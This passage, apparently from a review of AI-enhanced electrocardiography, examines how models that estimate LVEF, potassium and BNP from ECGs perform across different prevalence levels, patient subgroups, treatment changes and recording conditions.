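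Newer models are easier to obtain. Bollmann and colleagues describe several general-purpose ECG networks that their developers have published openly. One of them, ECG-FM, reached an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting an LVEF of 40% or below. Another, DeepECG-SSL, was developed using data from 11 sources. A hospital can adapt such a network to its own patients with relatively few ultrasound results, but the adapted network is a new model, and its accuracy may differ from the accuracy published for the original.

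### Prevalence and referral

A model can keep the same sensitivity and specificity in a new clinic and still be much less useful there. In *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice*, Hakim, Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that a device from the company Tempus had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 83.0% for low LVEF. The US-cleared device may not rely on the ECG alone, because its inputs can include the patient's age and sex, according to Innolitics, a firm that summarises regulatory filings. The table applies those two figures to 1,000 people at three levels of prevalence.

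| | 2% have low LVEF | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 17 | 86 | 257 |
| Cases missed | 3 | 14 | 43 |
| False alarms | 167 | 153 | 119 |
| Positive results that are correct | 9% | 36% | 68% |
| Negative results that are correct | 99.7% | 98% | 93% |

When the share of patients with a low LVEF rises from 2% to 10%, the device flags more real cases. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most people are healthy in both groups. At 30%, which might describe a specialist heart clinic, most flagged patients have a low LVEF, but so does one in fifteen of the patients the device clears.

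Nearly all the published evidence comes from the middle of this range. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (2026) combines five external validations, including those by Carter et al. and König et al., and reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. Prevalence in the five ranged from 6.0% to 15.6%. None tested a population like the one in Russia, where fewer than 1% had a low LVEF.

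Carter and colleagues studied patients whose doctors had ordered an ultrasound. They call these patients "generally unselected" and included people with any kind of heart disease, but the ultrasound order was itself a form of selection. About 24% had a history of heart failure and 18% had had a heart attack. Results from such patients can make a model look more useful for screening than it is, partly, but not only, because prevalence is low in the wider population.

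Sensitivity also depends on how severe the cases are. The device found 92% of patients with an LVEF of 30% or below, but only about 77% of those between 30% and 40%. Doctors refer people with symptoms, whose hearts tend to be weaker. If the cases among people screened are mostly milder, sensitivity will be lower than 84.5%, even with the same device and cut-off.

Detecting a low LVEF is also less useful when the patient's doctor already knows about it. If the patient has diagnosed heart failure, the detection still counts as a success, but it may not change treatment. Screening is meant to find people whom nobody suspects. To show how well a model does this, a validation study would need to report sensitivity separately for people without a previous diagnosis. Encouragingly, Carter and colleagues found that the device separated low from normal LVEF better in patients without a history of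 heart failure than in those with one.

Referral can also make the model look worse, because referred patients with a normal LVEF often have another heart problem that can cause a false positive. Specificity may therefore be higher in a healthier population, as it was in Russia and, after correction, in Kenya.

Advocates of screening reasonably argue that the device can be useful even though few of its flags are correct, because it only has to choose whom to scan. The ECG is cheap, and often the patient has already had one. At 2% prevalence, scanning all 1,000 people in the example would take 50 scans for each case found. Scanning only the 184 people the device flags would take about 11 scans for each case found, and would still find 17 of the 20 cases.

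Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary scans one is willing to accept to find a single case. Net benefit, the measure that Hakim and colleagues used to compare their device with default approaches to screening, makes this explicit:

Net benefit = cases found − (false alarms ÷ acceptable false alarms per case)

In the example, using the device has a higher net benefit than scanning nobody or scanning everyone if finding one case justifies between 10 and about 290 unnecessary scans. Scanning nobody is better below that range, and scanning everyone is better above it. The range is wide enough to include many reasonable views about how many unnecessary scans are acceptable.

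The case for using AI to choose who gets an ultrasound is strongest where ultrasound is scarce and weak hearts are common. In the Kenyan facilities, doctors would need to scan only two or three flagged patients to find one with a low LVEF. The case is weaker for a general population like the Russian one, where the original cut-off missed 19 of the 26 cases and gave about 16 false alarms for each case it found. Lowering the cut-off to 0.0163 found 22 of the 26, but raised the number of false alarms to about 69 for each case found.

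An ECG model can easily do better than scanning everyone or scanning nobody. A clinic could also choose whom to scan by age, symptoms and a history of heart attack, or by measuring NT-proBNP. The model is worth adding only if it finds more cases than those methods for the same number of scans.

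## Whether the output follows the quantity it is named after

A model can stay accurate in a new hospital without responding specifically to the quantity it is supposed to estimate. For example, a model meant to estimate LVEF might detect heart disease of almost any kind. It would still flag most people with a low LVEF in any country, because they have heart disease, but reading its output as an LVEF would be a mistake.

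Researchers can check in two ways whether a model's output follows the quantity it is named after. They can compare the output with many diagnoses to see whether it responds to its target more than to other conditions. They can also follow individual patients to see whether the output changes when the true value does. A model that relies on a direct electrical effect of the quantity should do well on both checks, but one that relies on signs of age or long-standing disease should do badly on the second.

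### Response to other diseases

Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction*, examined five models that each detect a heart problem from the ECG: a weak left ventricle, a narrowed aortic valve, a leaking mitral valve, a thickened left ventricle, or "structural heart disease", which combines several conditions. A sixth model, which identifies a person's sex, served as a negative control because it should have no special connection with heart disease. The team also built six models for conditions outside the heart. The study used one randomly chosen ECG from each of 233,689 people in four groups, drawn from hospital records and long-term health studies.

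The method, a phenome-wide association study, comes from genetics, where it tests whether one genetic variant is associated with each of a wide range of diseases. Here a model's score replaces the variant. The team grouped the diagnosis codes in people's records by condition, then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of each condition change with the score. Each model therefore has a list of association strengths, one per condition, and the correlation between two models' lists measures how similar their patterns are.

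In this invented example, a higher number means a stronger association and zero means none:

| | Weak-ventricle model | Narrowed-valve model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ventricle | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Kidney disease | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Migraine | 0 | 0 |

The two lists have a correlation of 0.92, even though each model responds most strongly to its own target. Two models with a high correlation therefore respond to broadly the same diseases, but a doctor might still learn something from the difference between them.

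The real lists had correlations between 0.65 and 0.99. Each of the five heart models was associated with its target, but it was associated about as strongly or more strongly with a broad range of other heart and circulatory diseases. The same was true for diseases that people developed later. The odds of an association were 2.2 to 4.4 times as high for cardiovascular conditions as for others, so the scores did not simply rise with every illness. The sex model did not show this pattern, and the models for conditions outside the heart did not resemble one another in this way.

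Some of the overlap is unavoidable. A narrowed aortic valve makes the ventricle thicken and can eventually weaken it, so even a perfect test for the narrowed valve would be associated with thickening and weakness. The structural heart disease model is also designed to detect some of the other models' targets. The best comparison would be with the ultrasound measurements. If measured LVEF had nearly the same associations as the LVEF model, the overlap would come from the diseases and not from the model. But a perfect test should still be associated most strongly with its own target, and the heart models often were not.

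Errors in the diagnosis codes could explain part of that. In *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* (Hughes, Theurer and colleagues, 2025), a network's AUROC for detecting heart failure with a low LVEF was 0.87 when diagnosis codes defined the condition and 0.94 when ultrasound did. Poor coding weakens a model's apparent association with its target, but it also weakens the associations with other diseases.

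Hughes and colleagues trained one network to detect 1,243 diagnoses from the ECG alone, first with records from Stanford and then separately with records from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. They checked whether the output for one disease could also detect another. They called two diseases "co-detectable" if each disease's output detected the other disease about as well as that disease's own output did, with an AUROC at most 0.05 lower. Of the 37 conditions outside the heart that the network detected best, 35 were co-detectable with one of four conditions: respiratory failure, chronic liver disease, kidney failure and neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells).

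The output for respiratory failure detected sepsis as well as the sepsis output did, with an AUROC of 0.84. These patients are often very ill and have several of the conditions at once, and a fast heart rate is common in many of these conditions. A doctor could not safely conclude from a high "sepsis" score that the patient had an infection.

Some results reflected only the patients' demographics. The network detected menstrual disorders with an AUROC of 0.84, but age alone reached 0.82, and a model that used age, sex and other demographic data reached 0.92 without an ECG.

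However, the ECG outputs did not all measure the same general ill health. Hughes and colleagues compared them with a published ECG score for the long-term risk of cardiovascular death. The outputs for individual diseases had AUROCs 0.094 higher on average, and the general score never did better for a disease that the network detected with an AUROC above 0.75. This advantage may be overstated, because a score trained on long-term deaths is not the best comparison for acute conditions such as sepsis. Some heart diseases did overlap with conditions outside the heart. Cardiac arrest and ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were co-detectable with 12 of the 37 conditions outside the heart. Otherwise the overlap was limited to a few pairs, such as lung congestion and heart failure.

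### Evidence that estimates contain something else

A model's score can also follow more than one measurement among patients who all have the same disease. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* applied an ECG model to people with confirmed hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle is abnormally thick. The model's score had a correlation of 0.30 with maximum heart wall thickness and 0.41 with NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The score may therefore follow this strain at least as closely as the thickness that defines the disease.

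Another check is genetic correlation, which measures how far the same inherited variants influence two traits. Brody and colleagues estimated the size and function of the left atrium from the ECG, then calculated genetic correlations between their estimates and the MRI measurements. Random error isn't inherited, so it should hardly lower these correlations. If the estimates differed from the MRI measurements only by random error, the correlations should be close to 1. They were 0.34 for the atrium's largest volume, 0.47 for its smallest volume and 0.62 for its ejection fraction. The team reasonably concludes that the estimates contain a substantial part of the inherited variation in the atrium. But the estimates also contain inherited variation in something else, perhaps the way electrical signals travel through the heart.

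For LVEF, the evidence comes from how well the estimates predict later events. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Predicts Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Future Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a different paper from the one on the ventricle's diameter, estimated LVEF from the ECG alone in 20,629 patients at a Taipei hospital. It compared the estimate with the ultrasound measurement as predictors of these events, using the C-index, a version of the AUROC for events that occur over time. The last two columns show results from a fuller model with ten ultrasound measurements, age, sex, body mass index and existing diseases.

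| C-index | Ultrasound LVEF | ECG estimate | Fuller model | Fuller model and ECG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in LVEF | 0.750 | 0.803 | 0.817 | 0.834 |
| Death from heart failure | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| Death from any cause | 0.591 | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| New kidney disease | 0.585 | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.717 |
| New diabetes | 0.550 | 0.606 | 0.652 | 0.657 |

An estimate that was only LVEF plus random error would predict these events less well than LVEF. Ultrasound readings also contain errors, but these are much smaller than the ECG estimate's, which averaged 7.4 points here. The ECG estimate must therefore contain other information about the patient. Adding it to the fuller model raised the C-index by only 0.003 to 0.017, so a doctor who has the ultrasound report and the patient's history already has most of that information.

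### Broad markers as screening tools

Croon and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the use of these models as yes-or-no diagnostic tests and support using them as broader markers of cardiovascular disease. In *Artificial intelligence and the evolution of the electrocardiogram*, Khera (2026) calls the ECG a "digital biomarker" and lists selectivity among the field's critical challenges.

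There is a good case for keeping the narrower models for screening. All five heart problems that Croon and colleagues studied show up on ultrasound. If a model for low LVEF flags someone who instead has a narrowed valve, the scan will find the valve problem, and the patient may benefit even though the flag counts as false in the study. A narrow target also gives the developer something definite to train and test against, and it gives the doctor a clear next step, whereas "raised cardiovascular risk" doesn't indicate which test to order.

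The effect of this lack of selectivity depends on who the patients are. Suppose a model flags 85% of people with a low LVEF, 40% of people with other heart disease and 5% of everyone else. The table applies these invented rates to two groups of 1,000 people. In the group from the general population, 40 have a low LVEF and 160 have other heart disease. In the group from a heart clinic, 100 have a low LVEF and the other 900 have other heart disease.

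| | General population | Heart clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 138 | 445 |
| Specificity for low LVEF | 89% | 60% |
| Flagged people with low LVEF | 25% | 19% |
| Flagged people with any heart disease | 71% | 100% |

In the general population, the model would be useful for choosing whom to scan. At the clinic, a smaller share of its flags would be correct, even though low LVEF is more common there, because the model has trouble telling low LVEF from other heart disease.

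### False positives that later develop low LVEF

Some people whom a model wrongly flags for low LVEF develop it later. In the 2019 Mayo Clinic study, patients with a positive ECG result and a negative ultrasound had a fourfold higher risk of later dysfunction than those with two negative results, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure*. König and colleagues found a similar ratio in Leipzig. Among patients in Taipei with a normal LVEF on ultrasound, Chen and colleagues found that those with an ECG estimate of 35% or below were 5.5 times as likely to develop a low LVEF as those with an estimate above 50%, after adjustment for age and sex (95% interval 3.4 to 9.0).

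This result could mean that the ECG changes before the ventricle visibly weakens, which is physiologically plausible because scar and stretched muscle can alter conduction while the rest of the ventricle compensates. It could also mean that the model detects heart disease in general, since people with heart disease are more likely to develop a weak ventricle, whether or not it had begun to weaken when the ECG was recorded.

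Some patients whom the Mayo model wrongly flags as having a low LVEF already have a mildly weak ventricle. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that 59% of the model's false positives had an LVEF between 35% and 49%, and that raising the cut-off for a low LVEF from 35% to 50% increased the share of correct flags from 35% to 63.4%. These figures don't match exactly, because the first implies an increase to about 73%. Both still indicate that many of the false positives had mild dysfunction, and such patients are more likely than others to fall below 35% later.

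That can't explain the Taipei result, because those patients had a normal LVEF on the first scan. In most cases, a fall from at least 50% to 35% is also too large to come from ordinary differences between ultrasound readings. The ECG must have contained some warning, but the comparison doesn't show whether the warning was specific to a failing ventricle. The same patients were 1.5 times as likely to have a major cardiovascular event and 1.75 times as likely to die of a stroke, which again suggests a broad marker of risk.

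*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* studied patients with left bundle branch block. Low LVEF later appeared in 38% of the false positives and 8.5% of the true negatives. Half of the patients had less than 117 days of follow-up, so some patients' first scans may have been borderline or misread. The block can also weaken the ventricle, so the result may not apply to people without it.

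Some studies don't report outcomes separately for false and true positives. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* followed 1,007 patients for two years. The model flagged 339 of them as having a low LVEF, correctly in 84 cases and falsely in 255. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 34.2% of flagged patients and 11.9% of the others. If all 84 true positives had an event, the rate among the false positives would be only about 12.5%, almost the same as among unflagged patients. That assumption is extreme, but it can't be ruled out by comparing only flagged and unflagged patients.

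A higher later risk is a reason to take a flag seriously after a normal scan, perhaps by checking blood pressure, reviewing known heart disease or repeating the scan, but it does not make the original flag correct. In Leipzig, about ten in eleven of the false positives who had another scan did not develop a low LVEF, but they still had the cost and worry of a positive result. A health service planning its ultrasound capacity has to count everyone who was flagged and had a normal scan as a false positive, including those whose LVEF later falls. It also needs to know when to repeat the scan and whether earlier treatment would help, which can't be worked out from the higher risk alone.

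### How an output can fail to follow change

Suppose a model's estimate depends on the true value, on fixed features of the patient and on random error:

Estimate = a × true value + personal offset + random error

The personal offset covers anything that stays the same between two ECGs, such as sex, body shape and an old scar. When researchers subtract a patient's first estimate from the second, the offset cancels:

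Change in estimate = a × change in true value + difference in random errors

When a patient's true value changes, the estimate changes by the same amount on average if a is 1, and not at all if a is 0. A model with an a of 0 could still have a good AUROC if people with high values tend to have high personal offsets. Only repeated measurements in the same patients can distinguish the two cases.

Potassium is the best quantity for this test, because dialysis can lower it by several mmol/L while the personal offset stays nearly the same.

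### Potassium during treatment

*Monitoring serum potassium concentration in patients with severe hyperkalemia* reports on 76 emergency patients in Taipei with a potassium of 6.5 mmol/L or above. All had at least two ECGs during or after treatment, each paired with a blood test taken at nearly the same time. The network used the twelve-lead ECG alone. Every patient received intravenous calcium, which protects the heart, and insulin, which moves potassium into cells, and 37 also had dialysis.

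Laboratory and ECG values both fell in both treatment groups, so the output was not simply a marker of chronic kidney disease. The clearest comparison comes from 18 patients who had a blood test and an ECG about 17 minutes after dialysis ended:

| Average potassium (mmol/L) | Before dialysis | After dialysis | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| ECG estimate | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

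The estimate fell half as much as the laboratory value, so a was about 0.5. It was too low before dialysis and too high afterwards.

The network's design caps its estimates at 7.5 mmol/L, which explains part of the gap before dialysis. Its estimates are also pulled toward the average for hospital patients, which lowers them when potassium is very high. But this pull can't explain the gap after dialysis, because a potassium of 4.1 mmol/L is already close to that average.

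Dialysis removes potassium from the blood quickly, and the researchers suggest that the pumps and channels in heart cells may take longer to adjust. The dialysis fluid contained only 1.0 mmol/L of potassium, which made the fall especially fast. The researchers suggest that a higher concentration might be gentler on the heart, but they present this as a question for further research.

Alternatively, the estimate may have stayed high because the ECG still had signs of kidney and heart disease. Most of the patients had chronic kidney disease or were on dialysis, and such patients often have high potassium in the training data. A series of ECGs over the next day could help distinguish the explanations. The estimate should move closer to the laboratory value if the heart was lagging, but the gap should remain if the network was responding to long-standing disease.

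Across all the paired measurements, the potassium estimates were 0.21 mmol/L too low on average, with limits of agreement from −1.96 to +1.54. An estimate of 5.0 could therefore correspond to a laboratory value from about 3.5, the bottom of the normal range, to about 7.0, a medical emergency.

The network was also much worse at recognizing when severe hyperkalaemia had ended than at detecting it initially. The team counted an ECG estimate of 5.5 or above as a sign of severe hyperkalaemia. This threshold had a specificity of 91.8% in an earlier test on patients at their first assessment, but 61.8% during and after treatment, when its sensitivity was 86.7%. Only 30 of the 153 follow-up blood tests still showed a potassium of 6.5 or above. These figures imply that the network flagged 26 of those 30, but also about 47 of the other 123, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false. A doctor who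 relied on them would often continue emergency treatment after the potassium had come down.

These results come from a favourable group, patients in whom the method had already worked once. The team excluded the 22 of 348 patients (6.3%) whose first ECG estimate of potassium was below 5.5, because a network that misses high potassium at the start can't show it falling. The exclusion makes sense for a monitoring study, and a doctor could apply it after one paired blood test. Most of the remaining patients had too few paired tests to be included, and those who had enough may have been sicker.

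### Estimates that stayed high

In three of the 76 patients, at least two ECG estimates of potassium stayed high after the laboratory value had returned to normal. All three had acute heart disease. Two had acute coronary syndrome, in which the blood supply to the heart muscle is suddenly reduced, and one had severe heart failure. Their LVEF averaged 37.5%, and low sodium, low calcium, severe anaemia and acidic blood were common among them. The estimates returned to normal within two weeks, as the heart problems subsided.

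These estimates were wrong as measurements of potassium. Further treatment based on them could push a normal potassium too low, which is especially dangerous for someone with acute heart disease. The conditions listed above can also slow conduction or change the shape of the ECG. As described earlier, raising sodium and calcium together removed the slowing caused by high potassium in guinea-pig hearts, so low levels of both might imitate high potassium in these patients.

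The researchers interpret the persistent estimates as a sign of cardiac risk, similar to troponin, a blood marker that rises when heart muscle is injured. They suggest that the patients may have been more prone to dangerous heart rhythms. The timing gives this some support, because an error caused by age or an old scar would not have disappeared within two weeks. The network was probably responding to a real, temporary electrical disturbance.

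But three patients are too few to show that a persistent estimate predicts anything. To test this, researchers would need to compare later rhythm problems and deaths in patients with and without persistent estimates, adjusting for known heart disease. The team believes its count of three may be too low, because few patients had further ECGs once their potassium was normal. The alarm would also be more useful in patients whose heart disease was not already obvious.

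The estimate can be wrong about potassium and still be a sign that something is wrong with the heart. In that case, a display that reads "potassium 6.2" leads the doctor to the wrong treatment and doesn't show the possible heart problem. A hospital that wants to use the output as a warning of cardiac risk should label it as one and test how well it predicts that risk.

### Changes in BNP and ejection fraction

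For BNP, researchers in Kobe trained a network to compare two ECGs directly. *Identifying heart failure dynamics using multi-point electrocardiograms and deep learning* first describes a model that estimates BNP from one twelve-lead ECG, with a correlation of 0.77 between the logarithms of estimated and measured levels. The second model receives two ECGs from the same patient, typically about six months apart, and sorts the change in BNP into one of three classes:

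- "Improved" means that BNP fell by at least 40% from a starting level of 100 pg/mL or more.
- "Deteriorated" means that BNP rose by at least 40% to a level of 100 pg/mL or more.
- "No change" covers everyone else.

Comparing two ECGs from the same person should cancel much of the personal offset. The AUROC was 0.89 and 87% of classifications were correct, but calling every case "no change" would have been correct 64% of the time in the full set of test pairs.

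The definitions make the task easier than detecting change, though. A patient whose BNP stays below 100 pg/mL always counts as "no change", even if it doubles from 40 to 80, and more than half of the BNP results were below 100. The model can therefore get many "no change" cases right just by recognizing that both ECGs look healthy. Separating rises from falls among patients who start well above 100 would be a better test of whether its output follows changes in a patient's BNP.

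The results for individual classes also need caution. When the model reported deterioration, it was right 63% of the time. For improvement, the paper gives only 20%, which doesn't fit with the 92.6% accuracy reported for the same class. With the published sensitivity of 94.7% and specificity of 71.2%, accuracy could reach 92.6% only if most of the patients had improved, and most had not. At least one number in that row must therefore be wrong or calculated differently from the others.

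The study also left out people who had end-stage kidney disease or severe obesity, or who were taking sacubitril/valsartan, a common heart failure drug that affects BNP independently of the patient's condition. These exclusions allow a cleaner test of the link between BNP and the heart, but they remove many patients a heart failure clinic would want to monitor.

For LVEF, Chen and colleagues fitted one line through each patient's repeated ultrasound readings and another through the ECG estimates, then compared the monthly rates of change. Across all patients with enough measurements, the R² was 0.115, or a correlation of 0.34. The correlation between single estimates and ultrasound readings was 0.60, so the network was considerably better at distinguishing between patients than at tracking changes within a patient.

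Some of this weakness comes from measurement error in the ultrasound. If a patient's heart hardly changes, most of the apparent change between scans is error, and even a perfect ECG estimate would not match it. In patients whose first ECG estimate was within 10 points of the first ultrasound reading, the R² rose to 0.351. A doctor could make the same check at the first visit and use the ECG for follow-up only in patients whose two readings are this close. But even in this group, the ECG estimates left about two-thirds of the variation in the rate of change unexplained, so they could at most suggest when to repeat the ultrasound.

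### Correcting an estimate with earlier results

If a network's estimates are consistently too low for one patient, earlier blood tests will reveal it, and the next estimate can be adjusted. Researchers in Taipei tried this for potassium with a linear mixed model, a statistical method that separates what is common to all patients from what is particular to each. In a simplified form that corrects only the personal offset, the calculation is:

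Corrected estimate = new estimate + [n ÷ (n + k)] × average past error

Here n is the number of earlier ECGs with a matching blood test, and the past error is the laboratory value minus the estimate. The constant k is the variance of the random errors divided by the variance of the personal offsets. If the two variances are equal, k is 1, so the method adds half of the past error to the new estimate after one earlier test and three-quarters after three. It would raise a new estimate from 5.0 to 5.3 mmol/L for a patient whose last three estimates were 0.4 mmol/L too low on average. The full method also adjusts how strongly each patient's result depends on the network's estimate.

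The team tested it on patients with several visits to two hospitals. The arrows run from the original estimate to the corrected one.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (mmol/L) | 0.410 → 0.363 | 0.407 → 0.366 |
| AUROC, potassium below 3.5 | 0.730 → 0.788 | 0.720 → 0.778 |
| AUROC, potassium above 5.5 | 0.884 → 0.915 | 0.888 → 0.908 |

The correction improved every result, and usually helped more as the number of earlier tests grew. Some of the gain comes from the patient's history rather than the ECG. The average of a patient's earlier blood results, with no ECG, detected low potassium with an AUROC above 0.70, almost as high as the uncorrected network's. For high potassium, the average reached about 0.78, well below the network's AUROC, so the ECG added much more.

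A correction can reduce the average error without making the estimates follow change any better, since adding 0.3 to two successive estimates leaves the difference between them the same. Adjusting the personal slope could help, but only if the patient's earlier results include both high and low values. In the study, the method performed poorly when a patient's past potassium levels varied widely, as they can in people on dialysis. It also requires a blood test paired with each earlier ECG, so it can't help at a first visit, and the correction may become outdated if a new heart attack or conduction fault changes the patient's ECG.

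## Patients, recordings and decisions for which the estimate can mislead

A model's overall sensitivity and specificity are averages, and it can do much worse in some groups of patients. It may rank those patients poorly, so that no cut-off gives good results. Or it may rank them well but give nearly all of them higher scores than other people, so that the usual cut-off flags too many. A hospital can raise the cut-off for patients whose scores are too high, but poor ranking requires a better model or a different test.

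### Age, sex and ethnicity

*Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (Guo, Pressman and colleagues, 2025) tested a device that records one ECG lead and the heart sounds for 15 seconds, so its results don't come from the ECG alone. The 2,960 participants were American adults who were having an ultrasound anyway, and 210 had an LVEF of 40% or below.

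The paper gives sensitivity and specificity for each group of patients but no AUROC. If scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without a low LVEF, the AUROC follows from the other two figures:

AUROC = Φ([z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)] ÷ √2)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and Φ converts it back. For all patients together, the formula gives 0.86, close to the measured 0.85.

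| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 to 50 | 69% | 87% | 0.87 |
| Aged 51 to 70 | 74% | 82% | 0.86 |
| Over 70 | 82% | 71% | 0.85 |
| Women | 74% | 82% | 0.86 |
| Men | 80% | 74% | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 72% | 79% | 0.84 |
| White patients | 82% | 77% | 0.88 |

With age, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, but the AUROC hardly changes. Older people seem to get higher scores whether or not their hearts are weak, so the device's single cut-off gives false alarms to 13% of people aged 31 to 50 who don't have a low LVEF and to 29% of those over 70. Men and women differ in the same way, though less. These comparisons are rough, because the youngest group in the table had only 16 cases.

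The lower sensitivity in Black patients could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap widely (58% to 84% for Black patients and 73% to 88% for White patients).

Larger studies of low LVEF have mostly found that AI ranks patients about equally well across ethnic groups. The review *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* cites a study of almost 100,000 patients in which the AUROC for an LVEF of 35% or below was high in all five groups. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, report that performance was also maintained when the training data were demographically unbalanced. But one cut-off may not suit every group even when the AUROC is similar, as the age results from the stethoscope show.

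Models for other heart problems have been less consistent. The same review describes a model for predicting heart failure that was less accurate in young Black women. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* cites a model for valve disease whose AUROC was 0.81 in people aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 in those over 80. It also calls that model numerically worse in Black patients, because the "prevalence detected" was 4.4% in Black patients and 10% in White patients. Those figures are evidence of a difference in accuracy only if valve disease was equally common in both groups.

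### Bundle branch block and pacemakers

In patients with left bundle branch block, a cut-off that worked well in Kenya, 9.7 out of 100, produces many false positives. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, applied Medical AI's ECG-only model to 5,689 twelve-lead ECGs from 2,813 Korean patients with the block. The AUROC for an LVEF of 40% or below was 0.93. At the 9.7 cut-off, sensitivity was 98%, but specificity was only 47%.

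This is because patients with the block tend to score above the cut-off of 9.7 whether or not their LVEF is low. Those with a low LVEF scored 69 on average and those with a higher LVEF scored 18, so the model flagged more than half of the patients who didn't have a low LVEF. Because the two averages are far apart, raising the cut-off until sensitivity fell to 90% would increase specificity to about 79%, if the bell-curve assumption holds. The block may not be the only reason for the high scores, since 53% of the patients without a low LVEF had a history of heart failure.

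A hospital could also retrain the model on patients with the block. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* compares an earlier version of the model with a copy trained further on such patients. The test used 1,334 ECGs, 710 of them from patients with a low LVEF.

| | AUROC | Low LVEF missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.899 | 24 of 710 | 366 of 624 |
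| Further training on patients with the block | 0.903 | about 199 of 710 | about 61 of 624 |

The AUROCs are almost the same, so the extra training mainly changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms. At its published cut-off, the retrained version misses 28% of cases, so it would be the worse choice for screening. Two models trained only on patients with the block ranked these patients less well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.84, probably because they had far fewer ECGs to learn from.

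The block also seems to affect how well the stethoscope ranks patients. Sensitivity was 94% and specificity 28%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because only 33 readable recordings came from patients with both the block and a low LVEF. For patients with pacemakers, sensitivity was 87%, specificity 41% and AUROC 0.74. In permanent atrial fibrillation, the device found all 11 cases of low LVEF but also flagged half of the other 52 patients. The models compared in Amsterdam also did slightly worse in patients with atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex.

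Of the stethoscope's 543 false alarms, 63% came from people with atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block, a pacemaker or a wide QRS complex. Guo and colleagues' counts imply that, among people without a low LVEF, the device flagged 52% of those with a wide QRS complex and 14% of the rest. A doctor can see a wide QRS complex on the ECG and so knows that a flag is less reliable in that patient.

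When a pacemaker drives the ventricles, the ECG mostly shows the artificial beat, which hides much of how the heart would conduct on its own. Many studies leave these patients out, but Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, included them in a test at an American children's hospital. In paced patients, the AUROC for an LVEF of 30% or below was 0.69. With an AUROC that low, a model could reach a sensitivity and specificity of only about 64% each, so moving the cut-off would not make it useful.

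### Children

For all the patients at that hospital, whose median age was about 11, the AUROC for an LVEF of 40% or below was 0.94. The team trained the network on 124,265 ECGs from the same hospital, far more than most children's hospitals have. When the team trained it on a random tenth of those ECGs, the AUROC fell to 0.88, and the AUROC for an LVEF of 30% or below in paced patients fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

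Yang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by taking the recordings with the least certain predictions, altering them slightly to cause errors, and adding the altered versions to the training data. With a tenth of the data, this raised the AUROC in paced patients from 0.59 to 0.67. The method helps a hospital with few recordings, but it didn't solve the underlying problem with pacemakers.

A small hospital might instead use a model trained on adults. Karabayir and Akbilgic report that the Wake Forest model, tested unchanged on children in Tennessee, had an AUROC of 0.97 for an LVEF below 40%. But only 60 of about 8,400 ECGs came from children with an LVEF that low. The children with a low LVEF were also older than the controls, with an average age of 13 compared with 9, so signs of age in the ECG could have helped the model. For an LVEF of 40% to 49%, the AUROC was 0.71. The paper doesn't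 give sensitivity or specificity at an adult cut-off, so it isn't clear how many healthy children the model would flag.

### Misplaced electrodes and noise

Even in a patient for whom a model works well, a poor recording can change the output. Pandey, Reyna and colleagues, in *Detecting and Correcting Electrocardiogram Limb-Lead Electrode Swapping via Deep Learning*, say that about 4% of acute-care recordings have swapped electrodes. Karabayir and Akbilgic cite misplacement rates of up to 64%, which presumably include electrodes that are only slightly out of position.

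ECG machines can't be relied on to detect misplaced leads. In *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, the machine's software recognised none of the misplacements that human readers agreed on. According to the paper, common ECG software often wrongly reports signs of a heart attack or a reduced LVEF when leads are misplaced. Pandey and colleagues are developing a network to detect and correct lead swaps. It could check a recording before another model uses it.

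The most direct experiment on electrode position tested a commercial program that estimates the risk that a person has intermittent atrial fibrillation, on a four-level scale, rather than a blood test result or heart-imaging measurement. In *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*, Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) recorded electrocardiograms from 30 people under 12 conditions, including with the chest electrodes one rib space too high or too low.

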